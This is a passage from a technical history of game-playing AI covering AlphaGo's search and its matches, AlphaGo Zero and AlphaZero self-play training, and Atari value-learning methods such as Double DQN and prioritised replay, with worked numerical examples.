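| 52,200 | 48,200 | 4,000 | 1 | 0.114 | 0.114 | 0.357 |
| 110,000 | 48,200 | 4,000 | 57,800 | 0.121 | 0.166 | 0.300 |

For about the first 52,000 simulations, the program never tries C. C's score still rises, because the total number of visits grows while its own count stays at zero, and it eventually passes the other two. A single visit then shows that C has the better evaluation, and C receives every simulation after that. It overtakes A in visits after about 100,000 simulations and becomes the program's choice. AlphaGo could reach such totals within one move, because each processor thread could run about 1,000 rollouts a second and the program used dozens of processors or more than a thousand.

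How soon the search first tries C depends heavily on how good the alternatives look. If the winning chances after A and B were 45% and 40%, the search would try C after only about 1,200 simulations.

Chance also matters because real evaluations vary. If the first rollout after C ended in a loss, the evaluation would be −0.35, and the search would not return to C for more than three million simulations. A program may therefore find a rare move in one search and miss it in another, even with the same networks. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, discusses this kind of randomness in AlphaGo's best-known move and infers that the move must have had a very high action value to overcome its prior. The example suggests that, with enough simulations, a lead of ten percentage points over the next-best move is sufficient.

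### Which parts mattered

Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo on one machine, with five seconds per move, against five other Go programs. It won 494 of 495 games. Even when its opponents began with four free stones, it won 77% of games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. A version spread over many machines, with 1,202 processors instead of 48, beat the single-machine version 77% of the time.

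DeepMind's researchers also removed parts of AlphaGo and measured the Elo ratings of the reduced versions. Crazy Stone, the best of the other programs, had a rating of 1,929 on the same scale.

| How the program judged positions | With the imitating network | With a simple pattern-based predictor instead |
|---|---|---|
| Value network and rollouts | 2,890 | 2,077 |
| Rollouts only | 2,416 | 1,457 |
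| Value network only | 2,177 | 1,655 |
| No search | 1,517 | not tested |

The version of AlphaGo that combined the value network with rollouts won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of them. Silver and colleagues attribute this to each method making up for the other's weaknesses. The value network only approximates the results of strong play, while a rollout gives the exact score of a game played weakly. The versions also divided the machine's graphics processors differently, so the differences in their results do not come from the missing parts alone.

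Search added even more strength than either method of evaluation. The imitating network without search had a rating of 1,517, almost 1,400 points below the complete program. Extra hardware brought diminishing returns. With two seconds per move, going from one search thread to 40 added almost 700 points, but going from 176 graphics processors to 280 in the distributed version added only 28.

The self-play policy network beat the network trained to imitate human moves in more than four games out of five, yet AlphaGo played better when the imitation network supplied the priors. Silver and colleagues suggest that people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas self-play training concentrates the probability on the single best one. This fits the selection formula, which benefits more from priors that identify several moves worth checking than from priors that favour only one, but they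 presume this explanation and report no test of it. The self-play network was still the better source of training games for the value network.

The finished program learned from human games which moves to consider first, and it learned much of its judgement of positions from self-play. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero used no human games.

### The matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional (9 dan is the highest rank) and three-time European champion, played the distributed version in London from 5 to 9 October 2015. AlphaGo won the formal match 5–0, the first time a program had beaten a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* describes a second set of five games, played in the afternoons with only 30-second periods for thinking. AlphaGo won that set 3–2.

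After the match, the game-program experts Jonathan Schaeffer and David Fotland still expected AlphaGo to lose to Lee Sedol, a 9-dan professional with 18 world titles, according to Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*. DeepMind kept improving the program, and *AlphaGo tutorial slides* give the version that went to Seoul a much higher rating than the one in the *Nature* article. The component tests therefore apply to an earlier, weaker version than the one that played Lee.

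The five games took place between 9 and 15 March 2016. Each player had two hours, followed by three 60-second periods. AlphaGo won the first three games and the fifth, all by resignation, and Lee won the fourth. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, a collection of daily reports, DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis (2016) described the first game as level throughout, with complicated fighting that AlphaGo did not avoid.

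### Move 37 of game two

AlphaGo played Black in game two. With move 36, Lee placed a white stone on the fourth line from the right-hand edge, and AlphaGo answered diagonally next to it on the fifth line. This move is called a shoulder hit. Players usually make it closer to the edge, because a shoulder hit on the fifth line lets the opponent take solid territory along the side.

David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that the move broke all the conventions of Go and formed a pattern in the centre that eventually won the game. Lee took nearly fifteen minutes to reply. One commentator guessed that Lee had gone to wash his face and recover from the shock, but according to Fan Hui's later commentary, quoted in *Learning to Play*, he had left to smoke before AlphaGo played the move.

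Fan Hui also wrote that AlphaGo found move 37 only after White had played move 36. This makes sense because move 36 placed the stone that the shoulder hit presses against, but it also makes it unlikely that AlphaGo had been planning the move for some time.

In a post after the match, Google reported that a human would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing the move. The company took this as a sign that AlphaGo could look "globally" across a board and find moves that people would not consider or had learned to avoid.

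Opinions differ on how much the move contributed to the win. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), written for the tenth anniversary of the match, Hassabis calls it decisive and says that the stone was in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later. In DeepMind's own report on the day of the game, the professional Yoo Changhyuk said that Lee had played safely and then made mistakes when short of time, and he thought this had caused the defeat. Both could be partly right, because a good move can give an advantage that only later mistakes by the opponent turn into a win.

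*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) compares move 37 with the three alternatives that KataGo, a strong later open-source program, ranks highest. All three are on the left half of the board, far from the shoulder hit. AlphaGo later played on all three points, at moves 41, 61 and 89, so its choice at move 37 was partly about which area to play in first.

### Move 78 of game four

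By game four Lee had already lost the match. Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional who commented on the games in English, told Chris Garlock of the *American Go E-Journal* that Lee's approach was to take secure territory, let AlphaGo build a large, loose framework, and invade it at the last minute. Lee had tried this since game two, but it had not worked before.

AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the fourth game against Lee Sedol. Then, at move 78, Lee, playing White, wedged a stone between black stones in the centre. Commentators called the move brilliant, and AlphaGo's reply at move 79 was a mistake. The program resigned after move 180. According to the *Nature* article, AlphaGo was designed to resign when its estimated chance of winning fell below 10%.

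Hassabis tweeted during the game that AlphaGo had thought it was doing well and had realised its mistake only at move 87. WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reports that he then explained he meant only the value network's output by "thought" and "realisation". That output was about 70% at move 79 and "dived" at move 87.

Google put the chance of move 78 being played at 1 in 10,000, the same as for move 37. The selection formula suggests how AlphaGo could have missed such a move. In searches from earlier positions, Lee's wedge would have received few visits or none, like move C in the example, so AlphaGo could have entered the position without examining the danger.

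The wedge's prior cannot be the whole explanation, because it no longer mattered once Lee had played the move. AlphaGo searched from the new position and still chose a bad reply, and the value network's estimate stayed high for several more moves. The program must also have misjudged the positions that followed, through errors in the value network, in the rollouts or in its priors for the next moves. The published figures do not separate these causes. Later Go programs also had weaknesses that an opponent could exploit repeatedly.

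Move 78 may also not have been objectively good. On the day of the game, a Go player writing as apetresc (2016) asked in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* whether it worked against the best defence. If AlphaGo had replied one intersection away from where it did, Lee, playing White, might have had nothing better than a ko, a fight over repeated captures, which he would probably have lost. In June 2016 DeepMind's Aja Huang said that a corrected version of AlphaGo kept its advantage after the move. This evidence suggests that the move posed a very difficult problem and that Lee won because AlphaGo failed to solve it.

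### What the numbers measure

AlphaGo's search produces several figures for every candidate move. The *Nature* article shows them for one position from an informal game against Fan Hui: the policy network's prior, the value network's estimates, the average rollout results, and the share of simulations that went to each move. It also shows the continuation AlphaGo predicted. Fan Hui played a different reply, but in his commentary after the game he preferred the predicted one.

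The prior of 1 in 10,000 is the imitating network's estimate of how likely a human player is to choose a move. It isn't a count of what players did in that position, which had almost certainly never occurred before. In the version described in *Nature*, the network learned from strong, mostly amateur players on an internet server, and its accuracy was measured by how often its first choice matched the player's move. That test provides little evidence about whether people really play moves rated at 1 in 10,000 that often.

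A low prior doesn't make a move good, since most moves that strong players never consider are terrible and have tiny priors too. Move 37 was different because AlphaGo chose it despite its low prior. The program plays the move with the most visits, so the search must have visited move 37 more than any other. The evaluations led the search to favour the move even though the prior worked against it, so imitation of human choices at that point cannot explain the decision.

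This gives some support to Silver's view, in *AI Finds A Way*, that self-play is a creative process. The value network had learned from self-play games and could have rated the resulting positions higher than human players would. But at least in the *Nature* version, half of each evaluation came from rollouts, which used a policy trained on human games. To find out which half rated the move more highly, one would have to rerun the search on that position with each half switched off in turn.

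AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning ignores the margin, because training rewarded a win by half a point as much as a win by fifty. A program that is ahead may therefore give up points to make the win safer, which is why some of AlphaGo's moves late in a game looked slack to commentators. In game five, Redmond thought AlphaGo's move 48 looked like a mistake, while DeepMind wrote in its report that an early move, apparently the same one, could have been "a creative and effective new move". AlphaGo won the game, but the win didn't settle which description was right.

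Players and developers made claims that went well beyond these figures. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* quotes Lee as saying that he had thought the program was merely a machine that calculated probabilities until he saw the move: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." In September 2016, DeepMind published commentaries by Fan Hui, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang that included the program's own assessments during play. In *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"*, Garlock (2016) quotes Fan Hui's praise for AlphaGo's "great open-mindedness" and creative new strategies. A simpler explanation for this open-mindedness is the exploration bonus, which gives every legal move some chance of a visit.

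Hassabis repeated the claim of creativity in March 2026, and added that the move displayed "incredible foresight". The two claims need different evidence. If a creative move is a strong one that experts would hardly have considered, the low prior and the professionals' later respect for move 37 are good evidence that it was creative. Foresight would mean that AlphaGo chose the move because of what the stone would do a hundred moves later. The search could also have chosen it without foreseeing that specific use, because positions with a stone there tended to receive better evaluations. The stone's later usefulness fits both explanations.

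Hassabis writes that AlphaGo found a new strategy within Go, but that true invention would require a system to come up with a game as deep and elegant as Go.

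## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, 2017 and 2018: learning without human games

The first published version of AlphaGo searched during matches, but its networks learned from human games and from games the policy network played without search. In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which searched before every move of its training games and learned from what the search found. It started with random play and used no human games.

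Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that AlphaGo Zero uses search to improve its network. The network proposes moves, and a search that begins with those proposals usually finds better ones. Training then shifts the network's proposals towards the search's choices, so the next search has a better starting point. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol already used search in part of its training, because its value network learned from quick games played by the whole program instead of by the policy network alone.

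### One position through the cycle

AlphaGo Zero has a single network with two outputs for each position: $p$, a probability for every move, and $v$, an estimate of the result for the player to move, on AlphaGo's scale from −1 to 1. The network's input is the stones on the board now and at each of the previous seven moves, plus the colour to move. The search works much as AlphaGo's did but has no rollouts, so only the network evaluates new positions.

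At each move of a training game, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Early in the game, the share of simulations that goes to each move becomes that move's search probability, $\pi$ (pi). The program picks a move, plays the game to its end and records the result as $z$, which is 1 if the player to move in that position won and −1 if that player lost. Training then changes the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce this loss:

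$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities equal the search's. The third discourages large weights, which helps prevent the network from memorising its training data. Its constant $c$ is only 0.0001.

In a hypothetical position early in a game, the network gives three candidate moves, A, B and C, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and predicts a result of 0.10. The search values the positions after these moves at 0.10, 0 and 0.30, respectively. The table shows how AlphaGo's selection formula, with its constant of 5, divides the simulations among the moves.

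| | Move A | Move B | Move C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's probability | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Visits in 1,600 simulations | 538 | 185 | 877 |
| Search probability (training target) | 33.6% | 11.6% | 54.8% |
| Network's probability after training | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Search probability next time | 25.2% | 8.9% | 65.9% |

Suppose the player to move goes on to win, so $z$ is 1. The first term of the loss is (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81 and the second is 1.57, for a total of 2.38 without the small third term. If training moves the network to the probabilities in the fourth row and raises its predicted result to 0.20, the loss falls to 1.79. A new search then gives C almost two thirds of its simulations, even though the evaluations have not changed, so the next target for C is higher still. A real update changes the network much less and combines 2,048 positions from many games.

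AlphaGo Zero's self-play training has a separate target for each position, so a good move in a lost game can still become more likely. The result of the game trains only the prediction of who will win. In AlphaGo's self-play training, the training signal for every move was based on who won the game.

A program that learns from its own searches can still correct its mistakes, because the rules of the game provide information that doesn't depend on its own evaluations. The rules determine the result of every finished game and of any simulation that reaches the end of a game. A wrong evaluation can mislead the search for a while, but training on the results of later games pushes the evaluation back towards the truth.

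Tesauro had worried that a self-taught program would settle into a narrow set of positions in a game without dice. AlphaGo Zero's training added chance in two ways. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program chose each move at random, in proportion to how often the search had visited it, and afterwards it played the most-visited move. It also mixed random noise, with a weight of 25%, into the network's move probabilities at the root of every search, so that the search might try any move. A new version of the network replaced the current best in generating training games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against it.

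The program's designers still gave it some knowledge. It had the rules, a network structured to match the board's grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position produces an equivalent one. They also tuned the search settings in preliminary runs. But they let the program play any legal move, including the kind every earlier program had ruled out, which fills the spaces a group needs to stay alive.

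### From random play to 100–0

The first AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, taking roughly 0.4 seconds per move. If a game lasted 150 moves, that is more than nine years of search time, so over a thousand searches must have been running at once.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours, the two played a match under the same conditions as in Seoul, and AlphaGo Zero won 100–0. It ran on one machine with four of Google's neural-network chips, while its opponent used 48 across many machines.

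DeepMind then trained a second AlphaGo Zero, with a network twice as deep, for about 40 days and 29 million games. Silver and colleagues rated it in a tournament with five seconds per move:

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

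In the last row, AlphaGo Zero's network chose moves without look-ahead, and its rating came within 100 points of the distributed program that had beaten the European champion. AlphaGo's imitating network was rated only 1,517 without search. AlphaGo Zero's network was much larger, but training on search results had evidently taught it much of what AlphaGo had to work out during play. Search still raised AlphaGo Zero's rating by more than 2,100 points.

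AlphaGo Zero's lead of 1,446 rating points over the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee came partly from its network's design, so learning from scratch can't account for all of it. To measure the design's effect, DeepMind's researchers trained four networks on the same set of self-play games and combined each with AlphaGo Zero's search. Replacing AlphaGo's plain convolutional layers with residual blocks, which make very deep networks easier to train by adding each block's input to its output, raised the rating by over 600 points. Using one network to predict both moves and results added about 600 more, even though it made the move predictions slightly less accurate.

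AlphaGo Master is the closer comparison because it used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and kept AlphaGo's hand-made inputs and rollouts. In January 2017, Master beat leading professionals 60–0 in online games. AlphaGo Zero later beat Master 89–11 in a 100-game match, close to the 87 wins expected from their ratings. This shows that a program can reach the highest level without human games. The match is weaker evidence that human games do harm, because the two programs also differed in their inputs and search.

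### Did it play a different kind of Go?

For a more direct test, Silver and colleagues trained a network with the same design as the three-day AlphaGo Zero network on games from the KGS server. They then measured how well each network predicted professional games that none of them had trained on. A lower error means a better prediction of who won.

| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
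|---|---|---|
| Human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The network trained on human games predicted human moves better than the self-play network did. It was also stronger at first when combined with search, but the self-play version was beating it within 24 hours. Silver and colleagues concluded that AlphaGo Zero "may be learning a strategy that is qualitatively different to human play". They also wrote that the human-trained network was better at predicting the results of professional games, but their table shows the opposite, so the sentence appears to be a mistake.

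These figures give the conclusion only weak support. Any player much stronger than the professionals must sometimes choose different moves, because professionals make mistakes. Many Go positions also have several moves of about equal value. A network trained on human games learns which of these people favour, but self-play doesn't train a network to match those preferences. Both effects would lower the prediction score without any difference in strategy.

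The self-play network's first choice, out of about 250 legal moves, was the professional's move about half the time. The longer training run matched human choices more often than the shorter one, although its network was also larger. This suggests that play does not move steadily away from human play as it gets stronger. The self-play networks also predicted the winners of human games better than the network trained on human games did, so their evaluations carried over to positions that people had reached.

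In the *Nature* forum that opens with Singh's *A big step for AI*, Andy Okun and Andrew Jackson of the American Go Association gave a more mixed description. They wrote that AlphaGo Zero's openings and endgames had converged on human ones, but found some of its middle-game judgements "truly mysterious". A better test of the claim would use only positions where the network and the professionals disagree, and check whether the human move is worse and whether the disagreements have a common theme. An overall accuracy score doesn't make these distinctions.

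Satinder Singh, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, argued for self-play in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* on the general grounds that a program that learns to imitate people can at best imitate them. This is true of a network by itself, but the limit doesn't apply in the same way to a complete program that also searches. AlphaGo's search had already used a network trained on human moves to find much better ones.

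### The order in which skills appeared

The clearest evidence of unfamiliar strategy comes from the training record. Silver and colleagues published games from several stages of the three-day run and counted how often various corner sequences occurred.

After three hours of training, the program concentrated greedily on capturing stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours, its play showed the basics of territory, influence and keeping groups alive. A game from hour 70 had several battles at once and a complicated ko fight, and White won by half a point.

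AlphaGo Zero found several of the established corner sequences, called joseki, that professionals use, and the ones it favoured kept changing during training. At 10 hours its most frequent corner sequence was a weak one. At 47 hours it was the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters a corner at the point three lines from each edge. Professionals also play this sequence, but AlphaGo Zero later came to favour a variation they had not known. Learning a human solution without seeing it and then replacing it is stronger evidence of originality than the prediction scores are.

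According to Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017), professionals had already begun to copy earlier versions of AlphaGo by trying the 3-3 invasion in tournaments. Nobody fully understood why the move worked, and the results were not yet consistently better, possibly because people did not know how best to continue after it. Some moves from AlphaGo's games against itself baffled even the best players, most of all in the opening, where a move's consequences are furthest away.

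AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only late in training, after much subtler ideas, even though they are among the first things a human beginner learns. A ladder is a diagonal chase in which one player threatens to capture a group at every step. The group escapes if it reaches a friendly stone on the way, and otherwise it is captured. AlphaGo hadn't faced this difficulty, because its inputs included whether a ladder would work.

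Silver and colleagues did not explain why these skills appeared in this order. Ladders were also difficult for Facebook's later open reimplementation of AlphaZero, which learned them slowly and never fully mastered them, according to *ELF OpenGo* (2019). Facebook AI (2019) reports that the program nevertheless won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, and attributes its weakness in ladders to how far ahead a player must look, often 30 moves or more.

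The search method makes this plausible. Each simulation adds only one position to the tree, so the search must go down the same line at least 30 times to follow a 30-move ladder to its end. It will do so only if the network already gives the right moves high probabilities, which an untrained network does not. People avoid the problem because they know the pattern repeats and can trace the diagonal across the board by eye. One distant stone can also reverse a ladder's result, and Tesauro had found that such abrupt changes are hard for a network to fit.

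The network's structure may be another reason. Convolutional layers combine each point with its immediate neighbours, so information crosses the board only gradually. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, compared a purely convolutional Go network with one that also had Transformer blocks, which can relate any two points directly. They froze both networks and trained a small extra output, or probe, to predict from their internal activity whether a group would escape a ladder. The probe was right in 59% of cases with the convolutional network and 80% with the network that had Transformer blocks. Half the cases were escapes and half were captures, but unclear answers counted as wrong, so the 59% somewhat understates how well the probe did.

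These networks had learned from human games, so difficulty with ladders is not unique to self-play. Distance alone can't explain it either, because even the weaker network had 20 convolutional layers, enough for information to cross the whole board, and the three-day AlphaGo Zero had almost twice as many. Ju and colleagues tested fully trained networks, so their results don't explain why AlphaGo Zero eventually learned ladders when it did.

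Many Go programs make ladder mistakes. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), these mistakes are most common early in training and when the program searches little, but they still occur with thousands of simulations per move. This fits the search-depth explanation but doesn't rule out the others.

*ELF OpenGo* reports that its network learned good middle-game and endgame moves at almost the same rate. A simple theory of learning by trial and error would predict that a program learns the endgame first, since endgame moves are closest to a reliable result and learning spreads backwards from there, as in the two-room example. One network handles all stages of the game, so what it learns about one stage may help in another, but this is also a guess.

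### AlphaZero and the Stockfish matches

In December 2017 DeepMind released a preprint on AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero that learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game but kept nearly all the settings the same. AlphaZero allowed for draws by predicting the expected result instead of the chance of winning. It did not use rotated or reflected board positions, because pawns move in only one direction. It updated each network continuously, without requiring a new version to beat the last.

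Chess was a harder test of the method in one respect, because excellent programs already existed. The leading one, Stockfish, scored positions with a hand-written formula and used alpha-beta search, which skips lines of play that provably cannot affect the choice of move. It examined about 60 million positions a second, compared with about 60,000 for AlphaZero.

The preprint *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* by Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) reported that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28 games, 25 of them as White, and drew the other 72. In a further 1,200 games that began from popular human openings, it won 290, drew 886 and lost 24.

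Chess programmers objected to the match conditions. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, detailed his objections to Doggers in *AlphaZero Chess*. Each program had exactly one minute per move, although Stockfish's developers had worked hard to make it spend extra time on critical positions. The version of Stockfish used was a year old, and it ran with more search threads than anyone had properly tested and far too little memory for storing positions it had already examined. Romstad expected that normal conditions would have produced many more draws.

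Romstad also called the "4 hours" highly misleading, given the hardware. AlphaZero's self-play ran on 5,000 of Google's chips, so a single chip would have needed more than two years to do the same computing. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained that the two programs had played the match on very unequal machines.

DeepMind answered most of these points a year later in the full report, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*). Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as it had in the computer championship it won in 2016. Over 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong library of opening moves, and it won matches that began from the championship's starting positions.

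AlphaZero was still clearly better in the longer match, but the share of draws rose from 72% to 84%, as Romstad had predicted. Its lead shrank from about 100 Elo points to about 52. The critics whose views chess24 summarised had gone further, implying that Stockfish might have won under fair conditions, which the new result makes very unlikely.

The hardware still differed because Stockfish could not use the chips that AlphaZero's network needed, so an exactly equal comparison was impossible. Silver and colleagues therefore reduced AlphaZero's thinking time. AlphaZero still beat Stockfish with a tenth of Stockfish's time, while examining about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish examined. Its network must have been much better than Stockfish at choosing which lines to examine, at judging the resulting positions, or both.

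In shogi, AlphaZero won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion. In Go, it won 61% against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, not the much stronger version trained for 40 days.

### Sacrifices and active pieces

Chess players took at least as much interest in how AlphaZero won. Chess programs, like chess teachers, usually value each piece in pawns, but AlphaZero often gave up pieces early in a game for advantages that appeared only much later. Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster who studied thousands of its games with Natasha Regan, said its pieces "swarm around the opponent's king with purpose and power" (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018, *AlphaZero*, DeepMind post). He thought it made its own pieces as active as possible while restricting its opponent's. The former world champion Garry Kasparov recognised a dynamic style like his own.

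In shogi, the champion Yoshiharu Habu noticed that AlphaZero moved its king to the centre of the board and still stayed in control, although this goes against shogi theory and looks dangerous to people. The grandmaster Maxime Vachier-Lagrave told Doggers that Stockfish's evaluation could stay level for about 20 moves in games that AlphaZero was already winning.

The training method explains why such play was possible. AlphaZero's network learned to predict results without being given piece values. Losing material lowers its evaluation only to the extent that similar positions tended to go badly in self-play. An engine that uses a formula with fixed piece values accepts a sacrifice only if other terms in the formula make up for the lost material. Silver and colleagues similarly take the sacrifices as a sign that AlphaZero's evaluation depends more on context.

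This explains sacrifices in general but not any particular one. An active piece, a trapped opponent and an exposed king often occur together, and we cannot determine from the games alone which of them raised the network's evaluation. Experts also tend to remember the spectacular wins. DeepMind published 20 games against Stockfish that Sadler had selected, but most of the 1,000 games in the match were draws. Sadler's remark that AlphaZero had a "very human sense of consistent purpose" describes how the moves looked to a strong player. Researchers later looked inside the network for the chess concepts it used.

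During self-play, AlphaZero also independently discovered and often played all 12 of the most popular human chess openings that Silver and colleagues examined. In shogi, it frequently played one of the two most common openings but rarely the other, which it avoided from the first move.

### The method in mathematics

DeepMind later applied the method to mathematical proof. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe AlphaProof, whose network proposes steps in a proof and estimates how many steps remain. A tree search tries the steps in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every proof. AlphaProof trained on about 80 million formal problems and solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, each after two to three days of additional training on variations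 of the problem. Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaProof learns from the steps of successful proofs instead of from search probabilities, and its training starts with human-written mathematics, code and proofs.

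## Better value learning, 2015 to 2019: from Double DQN to R2D2

AlphaGo and AlphaZero could search because they had the rules of their games. The Atari agents that followed DQN between 2015 and 2019 had no model of their games and, like DQN, relied on estimated action values. DeepMind's researchers improved these estimates by fixing faults in how DQN learned them, one at a time. The last agent in this line, R2D2, outscored the reference human on 52 of the 57 games in the standard Atari benchmark. Most of the evidence is scores, which show how much the agents improved but are a much weaker guide to whether they played differently.

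### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Q-learning's target uses the agent's highest estimate for the next state. Suppose two actions are both truly worth 10, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 9 or 11. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two is 11 unless both are 9, which happens one time in four, so it averages 10.5.

Overestimation grows with the number of actions. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, consider $m$ equally good actions whose estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1. The highest estimate is then too high by $(m-1)/(m+1)$ on average, which is 0.33 for two actions and 0.89 for the Atari's full set of 18.

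Each target also includes the excess in the next state's estimates. If every state added a bias of 0.5, as in the first example, and the discount factor were 0.99, the estimates would end up 49.5 too high. A uniform excess would be harmless because it would not change the ranking of actions. In practice the excess differs between states and actions, so the agent may prefer an action only because its value is more overestimated.

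Double DQN uses one set of weights to choose the next action and another to evaluate it. DQN already had a second set in its target network, so only the target had to change:

$$r + \gamma\, Q\big(s',\, \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\, \theta^-\big)$$

The current network, with weights $\theta$, picks the action, and the older copy, with weights $\theta^-$, estimates that action's value. In the two-action example, a second set of estimates with independent errors would average 10 for whichever action the first set picked.

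Van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN overestimated values in all 49 games they tested. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores fell as the estimates rose sharply during training. Double DQN learned both games much more steadily. In Pong, DQN played optimally despite a slight overestimate. Double DQN raised the median human-normalised score across the 49 games from 93.5% to 114.7%, with every other setting unchanged. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, at least, part of the gain came from keeping skills that DQN had learned and then lost.

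The correction is only partial, because the older copy comes from the same network and shares many of its errors. Just after each update of the copy, the two are identical, and Double DQN is briefly the same as DQN. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) explicitly trained two sets of action values. Its agent overestimated less than Double DQN and beat it on 47 of 57 games.

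### Choosing which memories to train on

DQN drew its training samples from memory with equal probability, regardless of how much it could learn from each. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) illustrates why this is wasteful with an artificial task called Blind Cliffwalk. The agent passes through a row of states, each with one right action and one wrong one. A wrong action ends the episode, and the agent receives a reward only at the end of the row. With ten states, random play succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, so almost everything in memory comes from failed attempts.

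Prioritised replay draws a stored step more often if the agent's estimate was far from its target when it last trained on that step. If $p_i$ is the size of this error for step $i$, plus a small constant, the probability of drawing the step is

$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\,\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\,\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha$ at 0, all steps are equally likely to be drawn. At 0.6, the setting for one version of the method, a step with an error of 1 is drawn about 16 times as often as a step with an error of 0.01. Drawing some steps more often than others would distort the averages that the network learns, so the agent makes smaller corrections from the steps it draws most often. New steps get the highest priority so that the agent soon trains on them.

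Schaul and colleagues found that prioritised experience replay raised DQN's median human-normalised score from 48% to 106% on 49 games, in tests that began from positions in a human expert's games. It raised Double DQN's median from 111% to 128% on 57 games, and agents learned about twice as fast overall. In Battlezone, Zaxxon and Frostbite, prioritised replay shortened the long delay before agents made any progress.

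Here too, most of the evidence shows that agents learned similar things sooner. Replay can help an agent learn more from a rare success, but only after the agent has had one. It can also favour the wrong memories. Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) point out in *Rainbow* that a random reward keeps producing large errors even when the agent has learned all it can about that reward.

### Separating the situation from the action

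In the driving game Enduro, steering hardly matters on an empty road but matters a great deal when a car is just ahead. DQN has a separate output for each action, so it has to learn from each action in turn that a situation is good. The dueling network of Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, splits its last layers into two branches. One estimates the value of the situation, $V(s)$, and the other estimates the advantage of each action, $A(s,a)$, meaning how much better or worse it is than the others. The network then combines them:

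$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{a'} A(s,a')$$

The last term subtracts the average advantage over the $m$ actions. Without this term, the network could add 5 to $V$ and subtract 5 from every advantage without changing any action value, so neither branch would have a definite meaning. Every update now trains $V$, whichever action the agent took.

Small differences between action values are a serious problem in some games. Wang and colleagues found that in Seaquest, after training with Double DQN, the average state value was about 15, but the gap between the best and second-best actions was only about 0.04. An error of 0.3% in one estimate could therefore reverse the order of the two actions. Roderick and colleagues described the same difficulty with aiming in Breakout.

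Wang and colleagues measured how strongly each of the two branches responded to every pixel at two moments in a game of Enduro. The value branch responded to the horizon, where new cars appear, and to the score. The advantage branch responded mainly when a car was immediately ahead. This fits the branches' intended roles, although two moments are weak evidence about a whole game.

The dueling agent's median score was 151.5%, compared with 117.8% for Double DQN, but only part of the gain came from the two branches. Wang and colleagues also limited the size of each update, and a single-branch network of similar size with the same limit reached 132.6%. The dueling agent beat that network on 43 of the 57 games, including 26 of the 30 that use all 18 actions, where sharing a state value should help most.

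### Longer targets and the spread of returns

With DQN's one-step target, a reward 30 steps away needs at least 30 successive updates to affect the first action's value. A multi-step target adds up the next $n$ rewards before using an estimate:

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+n},a')$$

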